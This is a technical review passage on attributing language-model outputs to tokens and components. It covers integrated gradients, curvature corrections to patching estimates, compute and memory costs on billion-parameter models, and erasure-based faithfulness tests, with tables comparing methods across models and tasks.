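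Their alternative keeps the single gradient and adds the curvature term $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, the same term that the estimate for token swaps leaves out. Here $\delta$ is the change that patching makes to a head's activation. To get $H\delta$ without building the Hessian $H$, the program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$ and differentiates the result. For large changes, a multi-step version splits $\delta$ into $K$ parts and corrects each, which shrinks the error bound in proportion to $1/K^2$. The term has to use the curvature of the whole downstream network, which was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched unit's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it.

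For example, one head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.77, the seventh largest of 144. The estimate from a single gradient was 0.17, which ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The table below gives the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with two people.

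| Model and task | Single gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | One-head IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The five-step correction nearly removes the error in two rows but barely reduces it in others. On Pythia, the one-step version overshoots and more than doubles the error. The remaining errors are puzzling because exact one-head IG should match patching. IG's error on Pythia stayed at about 18% when the number of steps rose from 10 to 35, and on Gemma both methods still have an error of about 41%. The gradient calculations and the patching runs may have measured slightly different things.

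The correction also improved circuits. In five of six combinations of model and task, the five-step version beat both single-gradient patching and EAP-IG on two measures of faithfulness. In the sixth, the names task with Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG recovered far more of the model's performance.

Zhang and Wang say that the correction scales because one product $H\delta$ covers all the heads, but $H\delta$ includes interactions between heads. Suppose the output is the product of two heads' activations, and both activations rise from 0 to 1. Patching either head alone doesn't change the output, but the corrections read from $H\delta$ give each head 1/2. Computing each head's correction in isolation requires a separate backward pass per head, which takes more compute than the forward pass that would measure the head's effect exactly.

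## What do these methods cost on models with billions of parameters?

The compute a gradient method needs depends mainly on how many forward and backward passes it runs. A single gradient takes one pass in each direction, which is little compute even for a large model. IG multiplies that compute by the number of steps, and scoring each output token separately multiplies it again.

### Counting operations

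Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with $p$ parameters takes about $2p$ operations per token. For a layer $y = Wx$, the backward pass can compute two things:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = W^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}.$$

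For a model with $p$ parameters, the forward pass takes about $2p$ operations per token. In the backward pass, the gradients with respect to the activations and the weights take about $2p$ each. Training needs both gradients, so it takes about $6p$ in total. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses the same figure for full gradients. Token attribution needs only the gradient with respect to the input, so it takes about $4p$. For $T$ tokens and $m$ steps, IG therefore takes about $4pTm$ operations.

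The table applies this to a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 50 steps. The times assume an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, running at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of its advertised maximum for 16-bit numbers.

| Calculation | Gradients | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 | $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.08 seconds |
| IG for one target | 50 | $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 4 seconds |
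| IG for 500 output tokens separately | 25,000 | $8 \times 10^{17}$ | 33 minutes |
| One target, prompt tokens interpolated one at a time | 50,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 67 minutes |
| 500 output tokens, prompt tokens interpolated one at a time | 25 million | $8 \times 10^{20}$ | 23 days |

With 70 billion parameters, every figure is almost nine times as large, so IG for one target takes about 35 seconds.

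The choice of target therefore affects running time more than the size of the model does. Explaining the summed log-probability of a 500-token answer takes only one run of IG, or about 6 seconds once the answer's own tokens are included. The table leaves those tokens out, so it somewhat understates the time needed for separate explanations. But if all 500 targets use the same path, they can share one forward pass at each step, which saves almost half the computation.

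The estimate also leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which grows with the square of the text's length. For a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, this adds about 2.5% at 1,000 tokens, but at around 40,000 tokens it equals all the other computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, $p$ counts only the parameters that each token uses, although the chip still has to hold all the model's parameters.

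### Memory

A model that only runs forwards can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. The backward pass needs many of them again, because the slope of a product or an activation function depends on its inputs. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, that means storing roughly 60,000 numbers per token in each of 32 blocks. At 2 bytes per number, 1,000 tokens take about 4 GB, in addition to 16 GB for the weights.

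A simple implementation of attention also stores a weight for every pair of tokens in every head, which takes another 2 GB at 1,000 tokens and 200 GB at 10,000. FlashAttention, a widely used alternative, works through these weights in small tiles instead of storing them all. Liang and colleagues adapted this for DeltaTrace's backward rules, so the method's extra storage grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

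Switching off weight gradients, which PyTorch's standard backward call computes by default, saves memory and computation. Storing them for 8 billion parameters takes another 16 GB, and computing them raises the number of operations by half. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) tested models up to Llama 3.1 8B and found that methods needing weight gradients used substantially more memory than methods working on activations.

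If the activations don't fit, the program can keep only the vectors that enter each block and recompute the rest during the backward pass. In the example, this cuts the stored activations from 4 GB to about 0.3 GB. The recomputation takes roughly one extra forward pass, which raises the total from $4p$ to $6p$ operations per token.

IG's steps don't depend on each other, so a program can process several at once. This keeps the chip busier when the text is short, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. Running all 50 steps of the example at once would need 200 GB for activations, so in practice the batches are small. Huang and Chan ran 16 steps in batches of 8 on a 48 GB card. On chips with at most 24 GB, *XU-RS* processed 8 samples at a time with a 3-billion-parameter model but only 2 with Llama 2 7B.

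The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB at 16 bits, more than an 80 GB chip can hold. One option is to put different layers on different chips and pass the activations forwards and the gradients backwards between them. Another is to compress the weights to 4 bits, which reduces them to about 35 GB. Huang and Chan compressed Llama 3.1 70B this way to run it on one 80 GB chip. The attribution scores then apply to the compressed model, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

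### Low-precision arithmetic

Sixteen-bit numbers save memory and time, but they can cause errors in the calculation. The older format, FP16, can't represent numbers above 65,504. *XU-RS* reports an attribution for Llama 2 7B that produced infinite or undefined values in FP16 but not in BF16, which has a much wider range.

BF16 gets that range by giving up precision. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the program stores logits in this format, a true logit of 20.05 becomes 20 and one of 20.07 becomes 20.125. A prompt that raises a logit by 0.3 could appear to raise it by 0.25 or 0.375, and adding steps would not make IG's scores add up to the true change. The program also rounds the interpolated embeddings, so with hundreds of steps, neighbouring points on the path can have the same value in some coordinates.

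The usual compromise is to run the model in 16 bits and add up the results in 32 bits, as *XU-RS* did when it averaged scores for Llama 2. Batch size can also affect rounding, because it can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a study of image classifiers, processed one input at a time to avoid losing precision.

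### Measured run times

Liu and colleagues timed one translation example on an RTX A4000 workstation card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027, although the cost model predicts equal times. With a short prompt, starting each operation can take longer than the arithmetic, so these timings are a poor guide to a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues estimate that IG with 20 steps takes about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient, as the cost model predicts.

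*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) scored the internal activations of Gemma 3n, a model with 5.4 billion parameters, on inputs of 128 tokens. A method that computes one gradient took about 0.72 seconds, and IG with 10 steps took about 8 seconds, 11 times as long. In Huang and Chan's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, IG with 16 steps took only 10 times as long as gradient times input, probably because of batching and fixed overhead.

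The run times in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) are much harder to reconcile with the cost model. The study used a chapter of *Harry Potter* to find which words help a model predict the next word, and which help it predict the brain activity of people reading the chapter. Each context was 640 words long, and IG used 20 steps. The table gives run times in hours on a single H100.

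| Model | Next word, gradient times input | Next word, IG | Brain activity, gradient times input | Brain activity, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 2.2 | 38 | 326 |
| Falcon 3 1B | 0.10 | 2.8 | 178 | 87 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 2.5 | 208 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.78 | 40 | 47 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.2 | 1.9 | 70 | 118 |

Integrated gradients (IG) should take about 20 times as long as gradient times input because it needs about 20 times as many gradients. For next-word prediction, the ratio ranges from 1.3 for Gemma 2B Instruct to 27 for Falcon. For predicting brain activity, IG on Gemma 2B appears to be 58 times faster than gradient times input.

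Some of these entries are probably wrong. For Gemma 7B on brain activity, the times for IG and for SmoothGrad, which averages IG over noisy copies of the input, are the same down to the second, and the time for gradient times input is exactly two days shorter. An entry for another dataset lists 28 hours within a day. Differences in how the jobs ran, such as waiting for data or sharing the chip, could explain some of the other discrepancies.

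The memory figures are odd as well. Explaining the next word with Gemma 7B supposedly took 2.4 GB at most, but its weights alone need about 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB even at 4 bits. On the second dataset, the peak was about 27 GB for both the 1-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. Since the figures depend on the dataset but hardly on the model, they may refer to the computer's main memory rather than the chip's. These tables therefore can't be used to plan hardware or to conclude that IG needs fewer resources than a single gradient.

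### Fewer or better-placed steps

Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 reduces IG's computation by a factor of five. On DistilBERT, as described earlier, this hardly changed the ranking of tokens but made the totals less accurate. *XU-RS* found a similar difference between rankings and totals on a 3-billion-parameter model. It uses expected gradients to explain a classifier's uncertainty about an answer, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares calculations on four artificial medical questions. The rank correlation compares runs with different numbers of samples, and the gap is the median difference between the sum of the scores and the change they should explain.

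| Reference | Rank correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The question without a key test result | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| Other questions from the training data | 0.995 | 0.065 |
| Zero vectors | 0.98 | 0.64 |

With zero vectors, the ranking was almost perfectly stable, but the total was off by more than half the scale. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that the values are right. When *XU-RS* switched to ordinary IG with 32-bit numbers and many more points, the gap for the first kind of reference fell to about 0.00001 or less. The change in precision and the extra points may both have contributed.

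Accurate values can require many gradients. For one question, *XU-RS* averaged IG over 128 reference prompts, using 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for the five that needed more. That took 73,216 gradients, about 1,500 times as many as IG with 50 steps, but only 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every reference. Checking each reference separately also prevents errors of opposite sign from cancelling in the average.

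The placement of the points can matter as much as their number. The simplest sum uses the gradient at the end of each interval. For $F(x) = x^3$ between 0 and 1, ten such points give 1.155, while the exact value is 1. Ten points in the middle of the intervals give 0.9975 with the same amount of computation.

Uneven spacing helps when most of the change happens in a small part of the path. In the earlier RMSNorm example, 20 evenly spaced points gave a total of almost 0 instead of 0.63. If the 20 points are instead at $\alpha = s^4$, with $s = 0.025, 0.075, \ldots, 0.975$, and each gradient is weighted by $4s^3/20$ to account for the uneven spacing, the total is 0.62.

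However, nearly all of that total comes from points where the embedding is less than 1% of its real size, which is where Liu and colleagues saw attention sinks distort the gradients. Spacing the points better makes the integral more accurate but can't correct a poor choice of baseline.

### Is IG worth the extra time?

Huang and Chan measured both run time and faithfulness on large models. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention with gradients taken inside the model. Value zeroing removes one token's content at a time inside the attention layers. The deletion score measures how readily the predicted label changes as the top-ranked tokens are removed. The last two columns use versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that keep the expected number of retained tokens equal across methods. Higher is better for all three metrics.

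| Method | Seconds per film review, Llama 8B | Deletion, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.231 | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.276 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.269 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.246 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.265 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| IG, 16 steps | 6.45 | 0.245 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
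| Value zeroing | 45.20 | 0.286 | 0.593 | 0.378 |

IG took ten times as long as the plain gradient and did no better on any of the three measures. On the 70-billion-parameter model, IG and gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores on comprehensiveness. That model ran with 4-bit weights, so its size may not be the only cause. Grad-ELLM had an advantage because Huang and Chan used the same measures to choose its number of layers for each dataset and model.

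These figures, together with Liu and colleagues' results on smaller models, make it hard to justify IG's extra computation only to rank tokens. IG is still useful when the scores need to add up to a change in the output, but 16 steps may be too few for that.

### One-pass rules

Methods that change the backward pass, such as AttnLRP, are designed to give better scores with the compute of one gradient, about $4p$ operations per token. DeltaTrace runs the model forwards twice and backwards once, which takes roughly $6p$. IG with 50 steps takes $200p$, about 33 times as much as DeltaTrace.

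These savings don't seem to reduce accuracy. AttnLRP beat IG by a wide margin on Llama 2 7B, as described earlier. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a recurrent memory, Liang and colleagues found that DeltaTrace had a better deletion result than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks. The main drawback is that someone has to write and check special rules for normalisation, attention and every new kind of layer, whereas an ordinary gradient works on any differentiable model.

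The same approach speeds up the scoring of internal components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) took 129 seconds on a set of reading-comprehension questions with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

HETA uses second derivatives, so it takes more time and memory than first-order methods. To make it practical, Pramanik and colleagues approximate the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, they compute the second-order terms in only the last six layers.

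### Masking with forward passes only

Masking every token in turn takes $T$ forward passes of $2pT$ operations each, plus one for the original text. IG takes $m$ steps of $4pT$ operations each, so masking takes less compute only when the text has fewer than about $2m$ tokens, which is 100 tokens for 50 steps. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, masking takes $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or 40 seconds on the H100 in the earlier example, ten times as long as IG with 50 steps.

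The comparison reverses for long answers. Each masked run gives the probabilities of all tokens in a fixed answer at once, while gradients need a separate backward pass for each output token. For 500 output tokens, masking takes about a fiftieth as many operations as separate IG runs. It also reproduces the exact scores of sequential IG with a hundredth of the operations that sequential IG takes at 50 steps.

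Masking a token leaves a decoder-only model's calculations for earlier tokens unchanged, so storing them saves about half the work of masking every token in turn. Masking whole sentences instead requires far fewer forward passes. A prompt with 40 sentences needs 41, which take less than half the computation of IG with 50 steps, but the results can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results of earlier runs to decide which parts of the text to mask next, so that it needs fewer runs. This suits prompts in which a few passages matter, but with a limited number of runs it could miss two passages that repeat the same fact.

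Pramanik and colleagues compared IG with ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results. On LongRA, ContextCite did worse than IG with Phi-3 14B, scoring 1.50 to IG's 1.95, but much better with Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 1.17 to 0.13. The measure, Soft-NC, can favour methods that assign higher average scores, so the size of this reversal is uncertain.

### Models without public weights

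Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights and activations, so people who use a closed model through an online service can't do it. Huang and Chan list this as a limitation of their method. A closed model's developer can run any of these methods, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

Masking is still possible if the service reports the log-probability of a chosen answer. If it returns only text, the user must generate several answers to each masked prompt and count how often a given answer appears. With 100 samples, a frequency near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small effects can't be distinguished from sampling noise. Computing gradients on an open model instead avoids this noise, but the scores apply to the open model, which may rely on different words than the service's model does.

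## How is the faithfulness of token scores tested, and what have the tests found?

The correct attribution scores for a real prompt are unknown, so researchers test faithfulness by removing tokens and checking whether the output changes as the scores predict. The way a test removes tokens can change which attribution method performs best.

### An erasure test on one sentence

Suppose a classifier gives "The script is clever and the cast is simply brilliant" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The sentence has ten words, so the top 20% is two words. The table shows worked examples for three invented rankings.

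| Top two words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant, clever | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| brilliant, simply | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| is, cast (random) | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The first ranking is best on both measures. The second is almost as good on sufficiency but hardly better than random on comprehensiveness, because "clever" keeps the prediction positive after "brilliant" is removed. With a cut-off of 10%, the test would remove only "brilliant" under either ranking, so both would score the same.

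DeYoung and colleagues made this test standard with ERASER, which included random scores for comparison. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for the gradient and 0.187 for LIME. Attention agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence but had lower comprehensiveness than the gradient or LIME, so agreement with people is a poor substitute for an erasure test.

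The scores are also hard to compare between models. For example, a ten-word text might contain five key words. One toy model gives a positive answer if any key word remains, and another only if all five do. The table shows the average drop in each model's output over ten steps, with one word removed at each step.

| Model | Best possible order | Worst possible order |
|---|---|---|
| Any key word is enough | 0.6 | 0.1 |
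| All five are necessary | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 is nearly perfect for the first model and the worst possible for the second. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates this problem with its own toy models and questions the cross-model comparisons in many influential studies. It proposes a normalised score that allows such comparisons but takes much more computation.

### Text unlike the training data

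A text with missing words may confuse a model simply because it looks odd. Madsen and colleagues found clear signs of this when they masked every input word for normally fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, which then did worse than always guessing the most common class. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* (2021) argues that tests should use altered inputs that still resemble the training data.

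One solution is to train a new model on the damaged texts. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test Hooker and colleagues designed for images. The test masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in every text, trains a new model and measures its performance, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than it does with random masking.

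Redundant words can make a correct ranking look wrong in this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the original model might rely only on "great". After the test masks that word, the retrained model can learn from "liked" instead, so performance stays high. Recursive ROAR recalculates the scores with the retrained model before each round, which should move "liked" to the top. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable clues among 16 features, recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

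The RoBERTa results below are percentages, where 0 means no better than random and 100 means that performance falls immediately to its level on fully masked text.

| Dataset | Gradient length | Gradient times input | IG, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25 | 17 | 35 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 51 | 41 | 57 |
| Medical records (anaemia) | 18 | 9 | 13 |
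| Medical records (diabetes) | 58 | 53 | 26 |
| Artificial reasoning, one fact | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| Artificial reasoning, two facts | 58 | 48 | 42 |
| Artificial reasoning, three facts | 34 | 22 | −28 |

IG did best on film reviews and sentence pairs, while gradient length did best on the other five datasets with about a fiftieth of the computation. The margins of error are wide for the medical records and the three-fact task.

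Retraining also has drawbacks. It evaluates a series of new models instead of the one a user wants to understand, and repeating it for a model with billions of parameters is impractical. The masking can also reveal the correct label. If the test masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains identifies a positive review, and the retrained model's performance can rise again. According to the 2021 study, this effect can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

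In their later work, Madsen and colleagues avoided retraining by including masked texts in RoBERTa's fine-tuning. They left half of each batch intact, and performance on intact text did not fall. They also used a statistical test to compare a model's internal activations on different texts. Masked texts consistently registered as similar to the training data only in models fine-tuned this way.

Results on this test also depend heavily on whether scores have a sign. When Madsen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute values on SST-2, IG's result fell from 106% to 45%, and the result for masking one token at a time fell from 171% to 55%, close to the 40% for gradient length. Only signed rankings can push the model towards the opposite answer, so comparing a signed sum with a norm such as gradient length partly measures this advantage.

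Masked fine-tuning builds on the mask token, which BERT-type models are already trained to handle. Madsen and colleagues suggest that further training with masked inputs could enable decoder-only models to handle masked inputs too, but they didn't test this.

### When the test resembles the method

An erasure test has to replace the tokens it removes with something, and an attribution method may use the same replacement as its baseline. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, ran IG from a baseline of zero vectors and removed information by setting embedding values to zero. Walker and Ewetz used end-of-text tokens both as IG's baseline and as the replacement for deleted sentences. This favours IG, because it scores tokens by their contribution to the difference in output between the real text and the kind of input that the test creates.

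The advantage can determine which method wins a comparison, and it may have done so when IG won Liu and colleagues' translation test with Gemma 3 4B. A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with a replacement that none of the methods uses.

Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. LIME, which fits its scores to how the model's output changes when words are removed, had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven ERASER datasets. But gradient norms beat LIME in a test that used BERT models with planted shortcuts and removed no words.

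Huang and Chan tried to reduce this bias by counting how often the predicted label flips, instead of measuring how much its probability drops. Even so, value zeroing ranked first with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Soft erasure

In an ordinary erasure test, tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 count equally if both are in the top 20%. Soft erasure also uses the size of the scores. Zhao and Shan took an earlier version made for classifiers and adapted it to models that generate text.

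The test first scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and then treats them as probabilities. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each coordinate of a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the others to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes coordinates with that probability instead. It then compares the new prediction $q$ for the next token with the original prediction $p$, using the Hellinger distance:

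$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v\big(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{q_v}\big)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that share no possible token. Zhao and Shan compared whole distributions because the probability of any single token often fell almost to zero after the text was changed, no matter which tokens were affected.

Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

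$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{removed}}}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\,H_0 - H_{\text{kept}})}{H_0}.$$

If $H_0$ is 0.8, removing the important parts gives 0.6, and keeping them gives 0.2, then both measures are 0.75. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for ERASER's sufficiency. Soft erasure still produces unnatural inputs, because the model was not trained on half-erased embeddings.

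Zhao and Shan used these measures to test their own method, ReAGent. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words that RoBERTa predicts, and raises the scores of the replaced tokens if the target becomes less likely. Across six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent's average Soft-NC on the related-word task LongRA was 5.40, compared with 1.87 for IG. The scale is logarithmic, and random token scores get zero. Averaged over three tasks, IG's results were between 2.4 and 3.4 for the GPT models but only 0.1 to 0.3 for the OPT models.

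Another test in the same study gave a different order. For the smallest GPT-2 model they tested, Zhao and Shan checked whether the words each method selected on LongRA included the clue to the answer and avoided the distracting sentence:

| Method | Soft-NC | Selection contains the clue | Selection avoids the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.79 | 47% | 47% |
| IG | 1.83 | 99% | 50% |
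| ReAGent | 4.01 | 93% | 71% |

IG and gradient times input had nearly the same Soft-NC scores, although IG found the clue twice as often. The number of selected words came from another method, which searches for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction, so a different cut-off could change these percentages.

Published soft-erasure scores also need checking. In the HETA paper by Pramanik and colleagues, the GPT-J results for five comparison methods match Zhao and Shan's averages over six models after rounding, but four of the five are listed under a different method's name. For example, the scores listed for ContextCite are Zhao and Shan's scores for gradient times input.

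The results for Llama 3.1 70B contain similar matches. IG's Soft-NC is 0.13 on all three datasets, the same as its average on OPT-6.7B in the earlier study, and ContextCite's 1.17 on LongRA equals the average for attention there. These numbers can't count as measurements of GPT-J or Llama, so they don't support HETA's lead over these methods or ContextCite's apparent advantage over IG on Llama.

### Keeping the same share of words

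Soft erasure has a more basic flaw. Because the scores are also probabilities, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan showed this with film reviews and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

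Random scores contain no information about the model, but they beat all three standard gradient methods because they left about four times as many words in the text.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0 average 0.39. To reach a target average of 0.5, the test raises them to the power $\alpha$ = ½, which gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps half of the words on average. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. The result still depends on the relative sizes of the scores, so two methods with the same ranking can get different results.

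Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, takes its gradients inside the attention layers. At a chosen layer, attention adds up a value vector $v_i$ from each token $i$, weighted by how relevant the token is to the position that makes the prediction. Grad-ELLM scores the token as

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $w_c$ is the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to coordinate $c$ of the attention output. The weight $\lambda_i$ is based on the similarity that attention computes between the two positions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This spreads credit over more tokens than the usual attention weights do. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

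The ReLU removes negative scores, so Grad-ELLM can't show which tokens made the output less likely. The derivation also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Because Grad-ELLM scores positions inside the model, part of a token's score may be due to earlier tokens.

The table gives average results after the correction for two sets of film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about short stories, and biographies. Higher numbers are better.

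| Method | Llama 8B, sufficiency | Llama 8B, comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B, sufficiency | Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| IG | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency, but none was clearly the best. DeepLIFT led by 0.001 on Llama 8B, and plain attention led on Llama 70B. On comprehensiveness, the three standard gradient methods did no better than random scores for Mistral.

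Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models, but its lead on the Llama models depends on BoolQ. On Llama 8B, it scored 2.40 on BoolQ and below 0.8 on every other dataset. Such high scores are possible because erasing part of a text can change the prediction more than erasing all of it. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth on Llama 8B and below attention on Llama 70B.

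The results also call for caution because they depend on how many words the test keeps. On short film reviews with Llama 8B, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept between 50% and 65% of the words. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need that much context to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

A variant of the test held the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that erasing words couldn't change them. Grad-ELLM's comprehensiveness on Llama 8B was then 0.500, below the plain gradient (0.516), gradient times input (0.523) and IG (0.511). Its earlier lead may therefore come partly from finding words whose removal changes the attention weights.

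### Replacing words with likely alternatives

Another way to avoid damaged text is to replace each token with others that fit the context. The probabilistic attribution of Shilpika and colleagues builds this into the score itself, as described earlier. In symbols, the score of position $t$ for a prompt $p$ and response $r$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v B(v)\,P(r\mid p^{(v)})},$$

where $p^{(v)}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $t$, and $B(v)$ is the probability of finding $v$ there given the rest of the prompt. The model doesn't output $B(v)$ directly, so the method obtains it with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of $v$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the remaining prompt after $v$, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

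Suppose only two tokens fit a position, and they are equally likely. The response has a probability of 0.4 with the actual token and 0.1 with the other. The average is 0.25, so the score is $\log(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.47$. A negative score means the response is less likely with the actual token than on average.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the scores by replacing prompt tokens with likely alternatives and generating new responses. Replacing tokens with scores near zero changed the response less often than replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores. In one case, Llama 3.2 1B gave a confused answer to a question about a text labelled "Passage". The second half of the label, "age", had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to "entence" in its place. The model answered coherently when the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", and also when they replaced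 only "age", making the label "Passentence".

They also compared probabilistic attribution with gradient times input, GradientShap, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent on six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They used three erasure measures and infidelity. To compute infidelity, they altered the prompt at random many times and measured the squared error between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change. Probabilistic attribution was usually the best method or close to it.

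Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking, and the comparison leaves out IG. The deletion test also resembles the method itself, because it replaced tokens rather than blanking them. The method is slow because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position of the prompt.

### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The task can matter more than the model. In Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion test, where higher is better, two different models gave the same pattern:

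| Dataset | Model | Random | Gradient | IG | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Llama 8B | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.262 |
| Long film reviews | Mistral 7B | 0.189 | 0.190 | 0.173 | 0.242 |
| BoolQ | Llama 8B | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.249 |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 0.234 | 0.306 | 0.281 | 0.258 |

On film reviews, the gradient and IG did no better than random, while value zeroing did far better. On BoolQ, however, both gradient methods beat value zeroing, a reversal that an average over the datasets would hide.

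The ranking of methods can also reverse between two tests on the same dataset. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the top-ranked tokens first, and a lower score means that the original label returns sooner. On long film reviews with Llama 8B, the gradient scored 0.136 and random tokens scored 0.172, so the gradient beat random at insertion, although it did slightly worse at deletion. The gradient's top tokens may be enough to restore the label, while deleting them from a long review leaves plenty of other evidence for it.

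Value zeroing had the best average deletion score on Llama 8B, but after the correction for kept words its soft comprehensiveness was 0.766, below the 0.779 for random scores. ReAGent, which led Zhao and Shan's comparison, had the lowest soft comprehensiveness on Llama 8B and beat only random scores on sufficiency. This reversal may be partly because Huang and Chan stopped ReAGent after 32 steps, while in Zhao and Shan's tests it needed between 108 and 364 steps on average to meet its stopping rule.

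The tests also don't establish whether the gradient or IG is more faithful overall. Gradient norms were far better at finding planted shortcuts in BERT, but signed IG was far better on film reviews with the mask-trained RoBERTa. On Llama 8B, the two differed by at most 0.014 on deletion and on both corrected soft measures. For choosing between them on a particular task, an erasure test on that task, with random scores for comparison, is more informative than a published average.

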